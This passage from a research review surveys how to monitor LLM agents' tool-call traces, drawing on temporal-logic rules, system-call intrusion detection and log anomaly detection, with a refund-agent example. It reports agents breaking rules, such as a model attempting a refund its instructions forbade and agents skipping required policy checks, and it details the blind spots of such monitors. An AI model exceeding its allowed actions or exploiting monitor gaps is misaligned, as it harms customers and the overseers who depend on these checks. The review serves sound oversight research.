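A prescribed model avoids this problem, but it can be out of date, and the log can also be wrong. *In System Alignments we Trust!* (Sommers, Sidorova and van Dongen, 2025) gives the example of a courier who rings a customer's doorbell without the system recording it. An alignment shows a skipped step although the courier did nothing wrong, and the same would happen if an agent used a tool that wasn't logged. The paper proposes relaxing the constraints that concern one participant at a time, such as the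 courier or the parcel, to see which relaxation makes the mismatch disappear.

A middle option is for an engineer to build the expected workflow by editing a recorded run. In *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (Anderson and Reza, 2026), the engineer imports an OpenTelemetry trace, cuts it down to the operations that matter, and marks each as required or disallowed. The paper tests this method on a small web service in which one component was never supposed to contact the database directly, with three kinds of fault added deliberately. Of 100,000 requests, 81,088 passed the check. In the rest, it found 6,985 missing operations, 7,445 disallowed ones and 5,982 that took too long. The check ignored the many operations in the traces that the design didn't mention, just as it would ignore the help page in variant 5. The test used ordinary software, which behaves much more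 regularly than an agent.

### Temporal rules

Anderson and Reza's method comes close to dispensing with a full workflow. The handbook distinguishes "closed" models, which allow only the runs they describe, from "open" ones, which allow every run that breaks no rule. Open models usually state their rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions on the order of events. The rule that the agent may not issue a refund before a policy check is

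(¬R) W C.

The symbol ¬ means "not" and W means "weak until", so no refund may happen before a policy check. The "until" is weak because the check need not happen at all, so a run with neither a check nor a refund satisfies the rule. Software can test the rule with a three-state automaton that starts in "not yet checked" and moves to "checked" if C comes first or "violated" if R comes first. Of the five refund variants, only variant 4 breaks this rule. Variant 3 breaks a second rule, that every refund must go to the card that paid for the order. The three superficial variants break neither rule.

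One policy check at the start of a run satisfies the first rule for any number of later refunds. A stricter pattern in the handbook, alternate precedence, requires a new check before each refund. Even then, a check on one order could satisfy the rule for a refund on another, unless the rule applies separately to each order *x*: (¬R(*x*)) W C(*x*). Rules can also conflict in ways that are hard to see. For example, if every refund must have a later review, and every review must have a later refund, no finite run can contain either. Combining the automata for all the rules into one reveals such conflicts before deployment.

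Some violations, such as a refund without an earlier check, are certain as soon as they happen, so a monitor can block the call. Others, such as never sending the customer a required email, are certain only when the trace ends, because the agent might still send it until then.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a rule language of this kind for agent traces. It illustrates the need for one with two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. Both start from the same prompt and end with the same answer. In one, the agent searches the files, reads one and searches within it before replying. In the other, it replies without calling any tool. The rules require a search before the answer, at least one call to `read_file`, and a tool result for every name the answer mentions. The first run satisfies all three rules and the second breaks all three. A detector that scored only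 the prompt and the final answer could not distinguish the runs.

Each rule in AgentLTL has a weight, and a run's compliance score is one minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. By default, a rule about the full sequence of calls has weight 4, and a rule about the exact arguments of one call has weight 1. In the paper's worked example, where the total weight is 46.5, breaking the sequence rule lowers the score by 0.09 and one wrong argument lowers it by 0.02. Elkoussy and Perez chose low weights for arguments because one arithmetic error early in their tasks makes many later arguments wrong. These defaults would suit a refund monitor badly, because a shop worried about payees would give arguments high weights.

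The benchmark has twelve types of task with loops, branches and lists, at five levels of difficulty, and correct runs contain 2 to 50 calls. The tools do simple arithmetic and have uninformative names such as `tool_a`. Seven models each did 360 runs per setting. Without enforcement, average compliance ranged from 0.60 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.91 for Qwen3.5-397B. Compliance and correctness often differed. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 on compliance but gave the right answer in only 43% of runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the full sequence.

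That second result shows a weakness of rules that software generates from a single correct run. In some tasks, the agent applies the same tool to every item in a list and adds up the results, so the order of the items can't affect the answer. A rule that requires one particular order treats this harmless variation as a violation. Every model failed the full-sequence check more often than any other check, so a monitor that raised an alarm on it would produce many false alarms.

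The software can also apply the same rules during a run. When it blocked a violating call and warned the agent, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it, compliance rose for five of the seven models. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it rose from 0.60 to 0.87. When the software ended the run after three violations of the same rule, compliance fell for three models. Elkoussy and Perez add that stopping an agent halfway through a transaction can itself cause harm. Sending the trace to a person avoids that risk, but the person may not see it until after the money has been transferred.

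A separate experiment tested the rule that everything named in an answer must appear in a tool result. Three models answered 160 questions about where functions and classes are defined in 16 Python projects, which produced 1,917 usable traces. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B gave correct answers without supporting tool results in 49.7% of runs and never gave a correct answer with support. A stricter prompt told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse. More runs then passed the rule, but for the larger models these were mostly refusals, which pass because they name nothing. Any rule of the form "every item must…" passes when there are no items, so the designer has to add a second rule requiring at least one.

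### Agents without an expected workflow

The main objection to checking traces this way is that many agents have no expected workflow. No one can list in advance the steps an agent will take to fix a bug or research a question. Even for ordinary business processes, Rehse and colleagues say few organisations use conformance checking, partly because process models are often unavailable, and also because of the amount of computation it requires and its focus on the order of steps.

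Checking for some of the most important deviations, though, doesn't require a full workflow. The rule about payees applies to every refund, whatever the agent did beforehand. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested a few such rules on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. One rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. In one task, a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make that refund even though its instructions forbade it. Their system, Agent-C, checks each proposed call against the rules before the call runs. To apply this rule, it looks up the order's payment method in the shop's database, because the trace may not include that information. A monitor that scores only the trace would need the same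 lookup, or an earlier tool response that includes the payment method.

Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with the rules in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With it, both reached 100%, because Agent-C by design never lets a violating call through. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, so the restrictions did not stop the agents from completing tasks.

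A short list of rules can miss harmful actions, because an open model allows everything the rules don't mention. If the agent gets a new tool for issuing store credit and nobody writes a rule for it, a thief can use that tool without breaking any rule. An agent can take many consequential actions through a general tool, such as one that runs shell commands, so the rules have to examine the arguments as well as the tool name. Novelty scoring can still help, since the first use of an unfamiliar tool or command is unusual even if no rule covers it.

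Grohs, Rebmann and Rehse (2025), in *Detecting Undesired Process Behavior by Means of Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tried another way to check a run without a model of its process, using knowledge from other processes. They generated runs from 6,232 published process models and added known errors to about half of them by inserting, skipping, repeating, replacing or swapping steps. To check a new run, their software retrieves the stored runs with the most similar embeddings. It then prompts a language model to identify the wrong steps, giving it the retrieved runs and the most frequent runs and activities in the log that contains the new run.

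On 1,559 held-out processes, the method recognised correct runs well, with an F1 score of 0.91. (F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of reported findings that are right.) It also did well on repeated steps (0.83) and inserted steps (0.79), but much worse on skipped steps (0.38) and swapped steps (0.23). A skipped check is the most important error in the refund example, and the language model can only detect it with information that the check belongs there. With no information about the log and no retrieved examples, its F1 for skipped steps was 0.00. Giving the model only the log's frequent runs and activities raised this to 0.39, and adding the retrieved examples made no real difference. The examples did help on a small, hand-made purchasing log, where F1 for skipped steps rose from 0.41 to 0.73.

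On the larger test, most of the method's ability to detect skipped steps came from the frequent past runs, so it has the same weakness as a discovered model. If agents usually skip the policy check, the frequent runs won't contain it either. The method also uses only step names, so it would not flag variant 3.

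## Evidence from system-call and software-log monitoring

Long before language-model agents existed, security researchers faced much the same choice about which part of a program's behavior to record. To detect break-ins on a Unix computer, they compared each program's behavior with its past behavior. Over three decades, they and later researchers on software logs tried recording the order of events, their arguments, the wording of messages and simple counts.

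### Windows of system calls

A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, recorded system calls because programs do their damage through them. They kept the names of the calls in order and ignored the arguments. The complete sequence of a run was likely to be new, but short sequences within it recurred reliably, so they used those to define normal behavior.

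Their method slides a window along the trace and notes which calls follow which, and at what distance. They illustrate it with a run of eight calls: `open`, `read`, `mmap`, `mmap`, `open`, `getrlimit`, `mmap`, `close`. If the window covers each call and the three after it, the software builds this table:

| Call | Next call | Two later | Three later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `open` | `read`, `getrlimit` | `mmap` | `mmap`, `close` |
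| `read` | `mmap` | `mmap` | `open` |
| `mmap` | `mmap`, `open`, `close` | `open`, `getrlimit` | `getrlimit`, `mmap` |
| `getrlimit` | `mmap` | `close` | |

Suppose a new run is identical except that its fourth call is `open`. Four of its pairs are missing from the table: `open` followed by `open` three calls later, `read` followed by `open` two calls later, `open` followed immediately by `open`, and `open` followed by `getrlimit` two calls later. A run of *L* calls, checked up to *k* calls ahead, contains *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs. This run contains 18, so its score is 4/18, or 22%.

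Directly-follows pairs are the special case *k* = 1. A larger *k* preserves more of the order. For example, it separates the two refund runs with three order lookups, because the refund comes two calls after the policy check in one run and two calls before it in the other. But it doesn't correct the ranking of the five refund variants. With *k* = 3, the harmless reordering scores 5/6, the skipped check and the extra help page both score 2/3, and the wrong payee still scores 0.

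Forrest and colleagues tested mostly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 messages through it, chosen to cover as many normal variations as possible, and these produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the table had only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Because the table recorded only the names of calls, it was largely insensitive to a message's subject line and content, but also to its sender and recipient.

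With the same window, successful attacks on sendmail produced between 0.3% and 4.2% mismatches, and two failed attacks produced 0.4% and 1.7%. Other programs scored between about 5% and 32% against sendmail's table. A configuration mistake that made two accounts forward mail to each other in a loop scored 1.8%, six times as high as the lowest-scoring successful attack. The score therefore did not rank events by harm in this early test.

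The study could not show how many false alarms the method would raise in daily use, because the researchers had added every new pattern from their test messages to the table, which guaranteed that normal mail would score zero. They also expected the method to miss an intruder who used another person's account, and a detector of refund fraud would miss this too.

The same group built on this idea in later work. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) added traces from real users and replaced the pairs with exact fixed-length sequences, which separated normal runs from attacks better. *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis* (Somayaji, 2002) built the method into Linux, where it slowed down any program whose recent calls looked unusual.

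### Four models on the same traces

In 1999, Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, asked whether a more sophisticated model of the same calls would do better. They collected nine data sets from eight programs, including fifteen months of print jobs at one university and 71,760 sendmail traces from a working mail server. They then fitted four models to normal traces:

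- Stide lists every exact sequence of six calls in the reference set and treats any other sequence as a mismatch.
- T-stide does the same, but also treats a known sequence as a mismatch if it makes up less than 0.001% of the reference set.
- RIPPER learns rules that predict the last call in a sequence from the calls before it.
- A hidden Markov model learns a set of internal states, with probabilities for moving between them and for the calls each one produces. It flags calls that it could produce only by an improbable step.

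The three sequence-based models raised an alarm when enough of the last 20 sequences were mismatches. This local count avoids the problem that fitness has with single deviations in long traces.

At thresholds chosen for high detection, stide, t-stide and the hidden Markov model each caught 96.9% of intrusions on average, and RIPPER caught 95.3%. T-stide consistently raised more false alarms than the others, and none of the other three was clearly best. The hidden Markov model was the most accurate on average, but it took about two months to train on the largest data set, compared with a few hours for the others. The program being monitored made a much larger difference than the model, as a single model's false-positive rates varied by orders of magnitude between programs. The worst results were on sendmail and the fifteen months of print jobs.

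Warrender and colleagues found that four quite different models gave similar results on the same system calls, so the choice of model mattered little. They concluded that the choice of data to monitor matters more than the method of analysis. The experiment supports only part of this conclusion, because all four models used only the names of calls and it did not compare different kinds of data. Most programs also had only one type of attack, and the researchers ran no tests of statistical significance and described their comparisons as suggestive.

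T-stide's poor result shows the risk of treating rare behavior as suspicious. A few routines dominate the data. A screen-locking program, for example, repeats the same five calls so often that its other normal sequences look rare. Similarly, if an agent reads hundreds of files for every email it sends, its normal emails would look rare.

Loops caused a related kind of false alarm. Traces of print jobs differed mainly in how many times the program read and wrote data, which depended on the document's length. If the reference set contains runs with one, three and four repetitions of a call, an exact-sequence detector treats two repetitions as new, while a hidden Markov model will probably accept them. In this data, mismatches in the number of repetitions were always false alarms.

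The study reports false-positive rates per decision, which are much lower than the rates per trace that a reviewer would experience. The traces were often about a thousand calls long, so Warrender and colleagues estimate that a rate of one in a thousand would mean flagging roughly every trace. Similarly, if a detector wrongly flags 1% of an agent's tool calls, independently of one another, it will flag about 18% of normal runs with 20 calls.

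### Scoring the arguments

Detectors that check only the order of system calls miss attacks that preserve the normal order. Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues (2003), in *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments*, attributed this weakness to information missing from existing models, and built a detector that scored the calls' arguments instead. They reported that it was more effective and more precise than earlier approaches, with little extra computation.

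Mutz, Valeur and colleagues (2006), from the same group, describe a later version in *Anomalous System Call Detection*. The software builds a separate profile for each system call a program uses, so it compares file names passed to `open` only with one another. Each profile contains several models of the call's arguments.

One model scores the length of a string. If the lengths in the reference set have mean μ and variance σ², a string of length *l* above the mean gets the value

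p(*l*) = σ² / (*l* − μ)²,

which is an upper bound on the probability of a length at least that far from the mean. Suppose file names average 20 characters with a standard deviation of 10. A name of 40 characters gets 100/400, or 0.25, and a name of 320 characters gets about 0.001. The second value is low enough to be suspicious, and for good reason, because some attacks hide instructions for the computer in very long file names. The formula makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it gives a gradual score where a list of known values would give only a yes or no.

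Another model measures how often characters repeat, regardless of which characters they are. The strings "passwd" and "matter" have the same profile because in each, one letter makes up a third of the string and four others make up a sixth each. The model can therefore accept an unfamiliar file name as long as it has the regular structure of ordinary text.

The researchers chose these features by studying how known attacks showed up in arguments. The features would not transfer well to the refund agent. A thief's account number is as long as a legitimate one and has a similar mix of digits, so neither model would flag the new payee in variant 3. Detecting the new payee requires comparing the account with the card used to pay for the order. Later experiments on agents have tested argument checks of this kind.

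Scoring arguments alone also misses omissions. Mutz and colleagues' detector ignores the relationships between calls, so it would give a normal score to variant 4, which lacks the policy check but has ordinary arguments in its remaining calls. *Detecting Intrusions through System Call Sequence and Argument Analysis* (Maggi, Matteucci and Zanero, 2008) adds a model of call order to models of the individual arguments.

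Mutz and colleagues found that their models' scores often conflicted, and that combining them with a simple weighted sum gave unreliable results. They instead used a Bayesian network, a probabilistic model of how several pieces of evidence depend on each other and on the conclusion.

### Log templates and changes of wording

Software logs are closer to agent traces than system calls are, because programmers write log messages in ordinary language. A shop's server might log "Refunded 40 dollars to card 1881". Before scoring this line, most detectors parse it into a template, "Refunded \* dollars to card \*", and two parameters, 40 and 1881. All refunds then count as the same type of event. An agent's tool calls don't need this parsing, because the tool's name and its arguments are already separate.

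Many log detectors then discard the parameters. DeepLog, published by Du, Li and colleagues in 2017, kept them and used separate models for the order of events and for parameter values. *LogDP* (2021) classes it with methods that learn from past sequences to predict the next event. The detector flags an event that is not among the most probable candidates. In the refund example, the order model could catch the skipped check, and a parameter model could catch a 4,000-dollar amount even if the refund came at the expected point.

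A detector that treats every log template as a separate symbol will mistake a reworded message for a new event. If an update changes "Connection to \* failed" to "Could not connect to \*", the event looks new although the software behaves the same. Zhang and colleagues found that logs frequently contain events and sequences absent from earlier data, according to *A Survey on Automated Log Analysis for Reliability Engineering* (2020).

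LogRobust (2019) replaces each symbol with an embedding of the message's text, so that a reworded message lies close to the original. A neural network then reads the sequence of embeddings. The reason for this approach, summarised in *Log-based software monitoring* (2019), is that logs change as software evolves, and a model that analyses them has to allow for this.

LogRobust is the closest forerunner of the attempts to make agent monitors ignore wording, and it has the same potential weakness. An embedding may place "Payment approved" and "Payment declined" close together despite their opposite meanings, because they differ by one word and concern the same subject.

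Researchers are still studying how well such embeddings transfer between systems. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that moving to another system changes the vocabulary as well as the frequency of events. Its experiment holds the classifier fixed and varies the text used to train the word vectors, to isolate the effect of having seen the new system's messages in advance. Adding tools to an agent causes a smaller version of this shift between systems.

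### Whether the labelled anomalies required sequence models

*Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Log Data* (Landauer, Onder and colleagues, 2022) reported that deep learning had outperformed conventional machine learning and also coped with unstable log formats. Three members of that team later assessed the evidence much less favorably. Their paper, *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2024), examined six public data sets and found that most of the labelled anomalies had no direct connection with the order of events and that simple techniques were enough to detect them.

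Their published code, *anomaly detection log datasets*, includes results for one of the most popular data sets, which comes from the storage system HDFS. The data set contains 12.6 million log lines but only 33 event types. Each sequence records what happened to one block of stored data, and 16,838 of the 575,061 sequences are anomalous. The detectors in the table used about 1% of the normal sequences as their reference set.

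| What the detector compares | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether any event type is new | 36% | 0.02% | 0.53 |
| Length of the sequence | 37% | 0.01% | 0.54 |
| Edit distance to past sequences | 58% | 0.10% | 0.72 |
| Pairs of consecutive events | 80% | 0.24% | 0.85 |
| Triples of consecutive events | 93% | 0.59% | 0.88 |
| Number of events of each type | 99% | 0.25% | 0.96 |

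The best of these detectors ignores event order completely. This helps because normal sequences often differ only by harmless reordering, as in variant 2 of the refund run. The three most common normal sequences in the data set, which occur 73,691, 40,156 and 37,788 times, differ only in where one event falls among the first four. Counting events removes such differences and reduces 21,690 distinct normal sequences to 257 distinct sets of counts.

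Discarding event order hides few anomalies here. Only 316 anomalous sequences have the same event counts as some normal sequence, and 17 of those also have the same order. A detector therefore needs order to distinguish 299 anomalies, fewer than 2% of the total, from normal runs.

The order of events has almost no bearing on the labels in BGL, a collection of supercomputer logs. The labels mark individual lines as anomalous. To get sequences, researchers cut the log into windows and, as *Leveraging Log Instructions in Log-based Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes, label a window anomalous if it contains at least one anomalous line, so rearranging the lines within a window cannot change its label. A detector that only flagged event types absent from its reference set reached an F1 of 0.993 on the individual lines.

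That figure may be too optimistic, because the code chose the reference lines at random from the whole period. *Try with Simpler* (2023) warns that mixing early and late data can hide unseen events, and instead puts all training sequences before all test sequences. With that split, the BGL test set contains events that are absent from the training set. In live use, each new event type introduced by a software update would cause false alarms until someone accepted it as normal.

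*What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?* (2024) used a different method and reached a similar conclusion about order. It found that most anomalies depended on which templates occurred and what they meant. It also notes that all the public data sets except HDFS label single log entries, and it calls for new data sets. The results therefore show only that using order could not improve a detector's score on these benchmarks, and order may still matter on other data. Researchers have few alternatives because privacy concerns mean companies rarely release production logs, as He, Zhu and colleagues (2020) explain in their paper on Loghub, a public collection of logs.

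For agents, a sequence model's high score is weak evidence until someone has tested a simple count of tool names on the same data. The test set should also include bad runs that differ from normal ones only in the order of their steps, such as a refund issued before the policy check.

### What carries over to agents

An agent with a fixed set of tools has a small alphabet of calls, like the programs that Warrender and colleagues monitored, most of which used about 40 distinct system calls. An agent that always handles the same type of request also repeats its routines. Short windows and counts take little compute for such an agent and are easy for a reviewer to understand. Automata learned from agent traces extend the same idea. The small alphabet is less useful if the agent does most of its work through one general tool, such as one that runs shell commands.

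Forrest and colleagues expected stable windows because most programs consist of fixed code, with system calls at fixed places in it. But a language model generates each tool call afresh, and may produce a different one when it receives the same request again. The system-call results don't show how large that variation is.

Arguments are harder to profile too. File names have a typical length and structure, whereas an agent's arguments may include an email, a search query or code. An unusually long email is rarely a sign of an attack. Payees and amounts can still have narrow profiles, so the designer has to treat each argument according to its type, much as Mutz and colleagues kept separate profiles for separate calls.

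The largest difference is that users give agents new tasks. Sendmail only delivered mail, and its table of normal patterns was nearly complete after 3,000 calls. Warrender and colleagues collected reference traces until fewer than one new sequence appeared per ten traces. An operator can apply the same test to an agent by plotting the number of distinct tool sequences against the number of runs. The curve should flatten for a refund agent, but it may keep rising for a general assistant as long as users find new uses for it. A detector based on exact sequences would then keep flagging legitimate work.

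## Repeated-run studies: how much agents vary when nothing is wrong

Sending an agent the same request many times shows how much its runs differ when nothing is wrong. This variation limits how sensitive a detector can be. If equivalent runs differ so much that the threshold has to be 0.5 to keep the false-positive rate at 1%, the detector will miss a skipped policy check that scores 0.25. A representation that varies less across equivalent runs allows a lower threshold, but this only helps if bad runs still change the representation.

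### Tool-sequence similarity and argument consistency

Yagubyan measured how much tool calls varied between runs. He gave six models 19 office tasks, such as looking up a colleague's address and sending her a message, and ran each model on each task ten times, producing 1,140 traces. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so differences between runs came from the models. He set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to 1.0, the default for most providers.

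His first metric, tool-sequence similarity (TSS), uses only the names of the tools. For two runs with name sequences *s* and *t*, it is

1 − EditDistance(*s*, *t*) / max(|*s*|, |*t*|),

and the TSS of a task is the average over all pairs of its ten runs. A value of 1 means that every run used the same tools in the same order.

Argument consistency (AC) compares the calls at the same position in two runs. If *A* and *B* are the sets of argument names and values in the two calls, their agreement is

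|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of name-value pairs they share divided by the number that occur in either. AC is the average of this over all pairs of runs and all steps that both runs reach.

Here are three invented runs of a task that asks the agent to find Alice's address and tell her that a meeting has moved:

| Run | `get_contact` | `send_email` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | name: "Alice" | to: Alice's address; subject: "Meeting update"; body: "Moved to 3pm" |
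| 2 | name: "alice" | to: Alice's address; subject: "New time"; body: "Moved to 3pm" |
| 3 | name: "Alice" | to: a stranger's address; subject: "Meeting update"; body: "Moved to 3pm" |

All three runs have the same tool sequence, so every pair has a TSS of 1 and TSS can't distinguish them. For runs 1 and 2, the lookups share nothing and score 0. The emails share two name-value pairs (recipient and body) out of four distinct ones and score 1/2, so AC is 1/4. For runs 1 and 3, the lookups score 1 and the emails again score 1/2, so AC is 3/4. By AC, run 3, which wrote to a stranger, is closer to run 1 than run 2 is, though run 2 is only a harmless rewording.

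The table gives Yagubyan's averages for each model, along with the number of different tool sequences in ten runs of a task.

| Model | TSS | AC | Different sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |
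| All six | 0.87 | 0.69 | |

Vague requests produced the most variation. On tasks such as "What should I focus on this week?", TSS averaged 0.79 and AC 0.52, compared with 0.89 and 0.72 on clearly specified tasks. If an operator sets one threshold for all requests, most false alarms will therefore come from vague ones, so a separate threshold for each type of request may work better.

### Whether structure is steadier than arguments

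Yagubyan hypothesized that agents choose tools much more consistently than they fill in arguments. The average TSS of 0.87 and average AC of 0.69 support this, and the difference is far too large to be chance. But the two metrics aren't on the same scale. Two sequences of two tools that agree on one tool have a TSS of 1/2, while two calls with two arguments that agree on one argument have an AC of 1/3.

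AC also falls when the order of calls changes. Suppose a fourth run calls `search_contacts` first and then makes the same two calls as run 1. TSS is 2/3, but AC is 0, because the extra call shifts the others by one position and the software compares each call with the wrong one. Yagubyan acknowledges this problem. A fairer test would compute AC only for pairs of runs with the same tool sequence. For Llama, the gap is small (0.71 against 0.65) and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The hypothesis is probably right about the direction of the difference for most models, but the study doesn't establish its size.

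He also compared consistency with correctness. Runs were correct 90.2% of the time for combinations of model and task with a TSS of at least 0.90, and 61.2% of the time for the rest. Part of this link comes from the grading, because a run that omitted a required tool counted as wrong, and omitting a tool in some runs also lowers TSS. Because TSS describes ten runs together, the result shows that tasks with varied runs go wrong more often, but not that a run that differs from the others is the wrong one.

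He bases his view that variation in arguments is benign on a correlation of only 0.12 between AC and correctness. But with at most 114 combinations of model and task, the data are also compatible with a true correlation of about 0.3, close to the 0.32 he found for TSS.

He recommends that monitors compare a run's first two tool calls with a reference sequence, because 60% of first differences between runs occurred there. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so the first two steps contained most of the calls. In the refund agent's normal run, the payment is the third call, so a monitor that checked only the first two would miss it.

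### Consistent behavior and wrong answers

A larger study, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), used a different kind of task. It gave four models 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The agent could search a collection of ten paragraphs, retrieve one, or finish with an answer. Each model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total. The last two columns show accuracy on questions where the ten runs contained at most two different action sequences, and on questions where they contained four or more.

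| Model | Different sequences | Accuracy | Two or fewer | Four or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% |

Question difficulty explains part of the gap, since hard questions lead to both more searching and more errors. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between varied behavior and errors remained significant for three models but disappeared for Claude.

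Consistency was much weaker evidence of a correct answer on the hardest questions, which the four models together answered correctly less than 40% of the time. In 61 combinations of model and hard question, the model used at most two sequences, and in 52 of those its most common answer was marked wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct answers in another form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", which leaves roughly 36 real errors. Questions selected for being hard should also have a high error rate. But the models were also consistent and wrong on some easier questions. Over all 200 questions, this happened on 5.5% to 10% for each model and accounted for 61% of Claude's errors.

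On average, consistent behavior is some evidence of a correct answer, but not proof. As with Fournier and colleagues' calculator, a novelty detector will score a habitual mistake as normal. Most of Claude's errors occurred where its action sequences barely varied, so a search for unusual sequences would not have found them.

Disagreement between runs helped predict wrong answers, with an AUROC between 0.62 for Claude and 0.78 for Gemini. But measuring it requires running the same request several times, which would also repeat any real actions, such as paying a customer a refund. Agreement at the second step alone was close to useless as a predictor, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.60, which is another reason to doubt that monitors should check only the first two calls.

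Variation also depends on the model and its settings. In a small test of 20 questions with five runs each, Claude and Gemini always repeated the same sequence at a temperature of zero, while Llama still averaged 2.3 different sequences. Mehta also gave the models 50 issues from five open-source software projects to fix through a command line, with five runs per issue. The standard deviation of the number of steps was 18% of the mean for Claude and 69% for Llama. GPT-5 took 10.5 steps on average and Gemini took 81.8. A detector that scores run length would therefore need a new reference set when the model changes, even though experiments on tool order suggest that different models can share one workflow graph.

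An agent's average success rate over many tasks can stay steady across runs even when individual traces differ considerably. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, the success rates of two models had standard deviations of only 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points over three complete reruns.

### The steadiest layer and the fields that matter

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that agents were substantially more consistent in their choice of actions than in the order. They ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task from two benchmarks, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. To measure consistency of choice, they compared how often each type of action occurred in two runs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical proportions and 1 when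 the runs have no action in common. For order, they used the same edit distance as Yagubyan.

Part of this result is guaranteed, because two runs with the same sequence always have the same counts, but it is still useful for the refund agent. Checking the policy before looking up the order leaves the proportions unchanged, so the divergence from the normal run is 0. Skipping the policy check gives a divergence of about 0.14. Edit distance wrongly ranked the reordered run as further from normal than the run that skipped the check.

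The two studies suggest that tool counts vary least between equivalent runs, followed by tool order, arguments and the wording of the final reply. Scoring only tool counts would therefore keep false alarms low, but it would miss every payment to the wrong account. Rabanser and colleagues also used a language model to look for rule violations in simulated customer-service runs. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind for all models, and neither tool counts nor tool order would reveal a wrong amount.

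Averaging consistency over all arguments hides large differences between fields. In the invented email runs, the subject line can vary freely, but the recipient should be the same every time. An operator can compute consistency for each field over repeated runs and score the fields that stay fixed, such as a payee or an order number. Fields that vary need a comparison that tolerates harmless differences. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani and Chong, 2026) proposes one for agents' outputs, using a language-inference model to check whether two runs contradict each other. This check should accept a new subject line, but an exact comparison is safer for account numbers.

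### Reworded requests

Yagubyan and Mehta both repeated identical prompts, so their results do not show how much variation a deployed detector will face. In a real reference set, runs also differ because customers ask for different things in different words. A threshold based only on repeated runs will therefore probably be too low. If the score is the distance to the nearest past run, the agent's own variation in tool order may matter little, since ten runs of a task in Yagubyan's study produced only one to three different sequences on average. New kinds of request are then the larger source of false alarms.

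A few researchers have changed only the wording of a task. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, used a language model to rephrase 200 single-step requests from a public benchmark and compared the resulting tool calls with the expected ones. The scores of nine models fell by 8% to 19%. However, 70–90% of the errors were mismatched argument values, and the authors attribute most of these to the grading. For example, when a request about the humidity in "Miami,Florida" was rephrased to say "Miami,FL", the models entered "Miami, FL", which was not on the list of accepted answers.

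Llama 3.1 70B was 82.5% accurate after rephrasing, with 35 errors in 200 calls. If 70–90% of those errors were argument mismatches, only about 4 to 10 calls had any other kind of error, such as the wrong tool. Rewording therefore seems to have little effect on which tool the model chooses, at least when a single call is enough. A detector that compares arguments as exact text would have the same problem as the grader, so it should first convert places, dates and similar values to a standard form.

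Other tests of rewording measure whether the agent succeeds, which provides little information about its path. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five rewritten versions of each task, with typos and abbreviations, and found that the loss of accuracy varied considerably between models. Gupta (2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in *ReliabilityBench*, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the requests were altered. The altered requests also contained irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, so rewording alone may not account for the drop.

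Gupta treats two runs as equivalent if they lead to the same end state, whatever the agent did on the way. This is a practical way to label superficial variation automatically, but if an order qualifies for a refund, a run that skips the policy check would count as equivalent to one that performs it. Labels for a detector need to account for the required steps as well as the end state.

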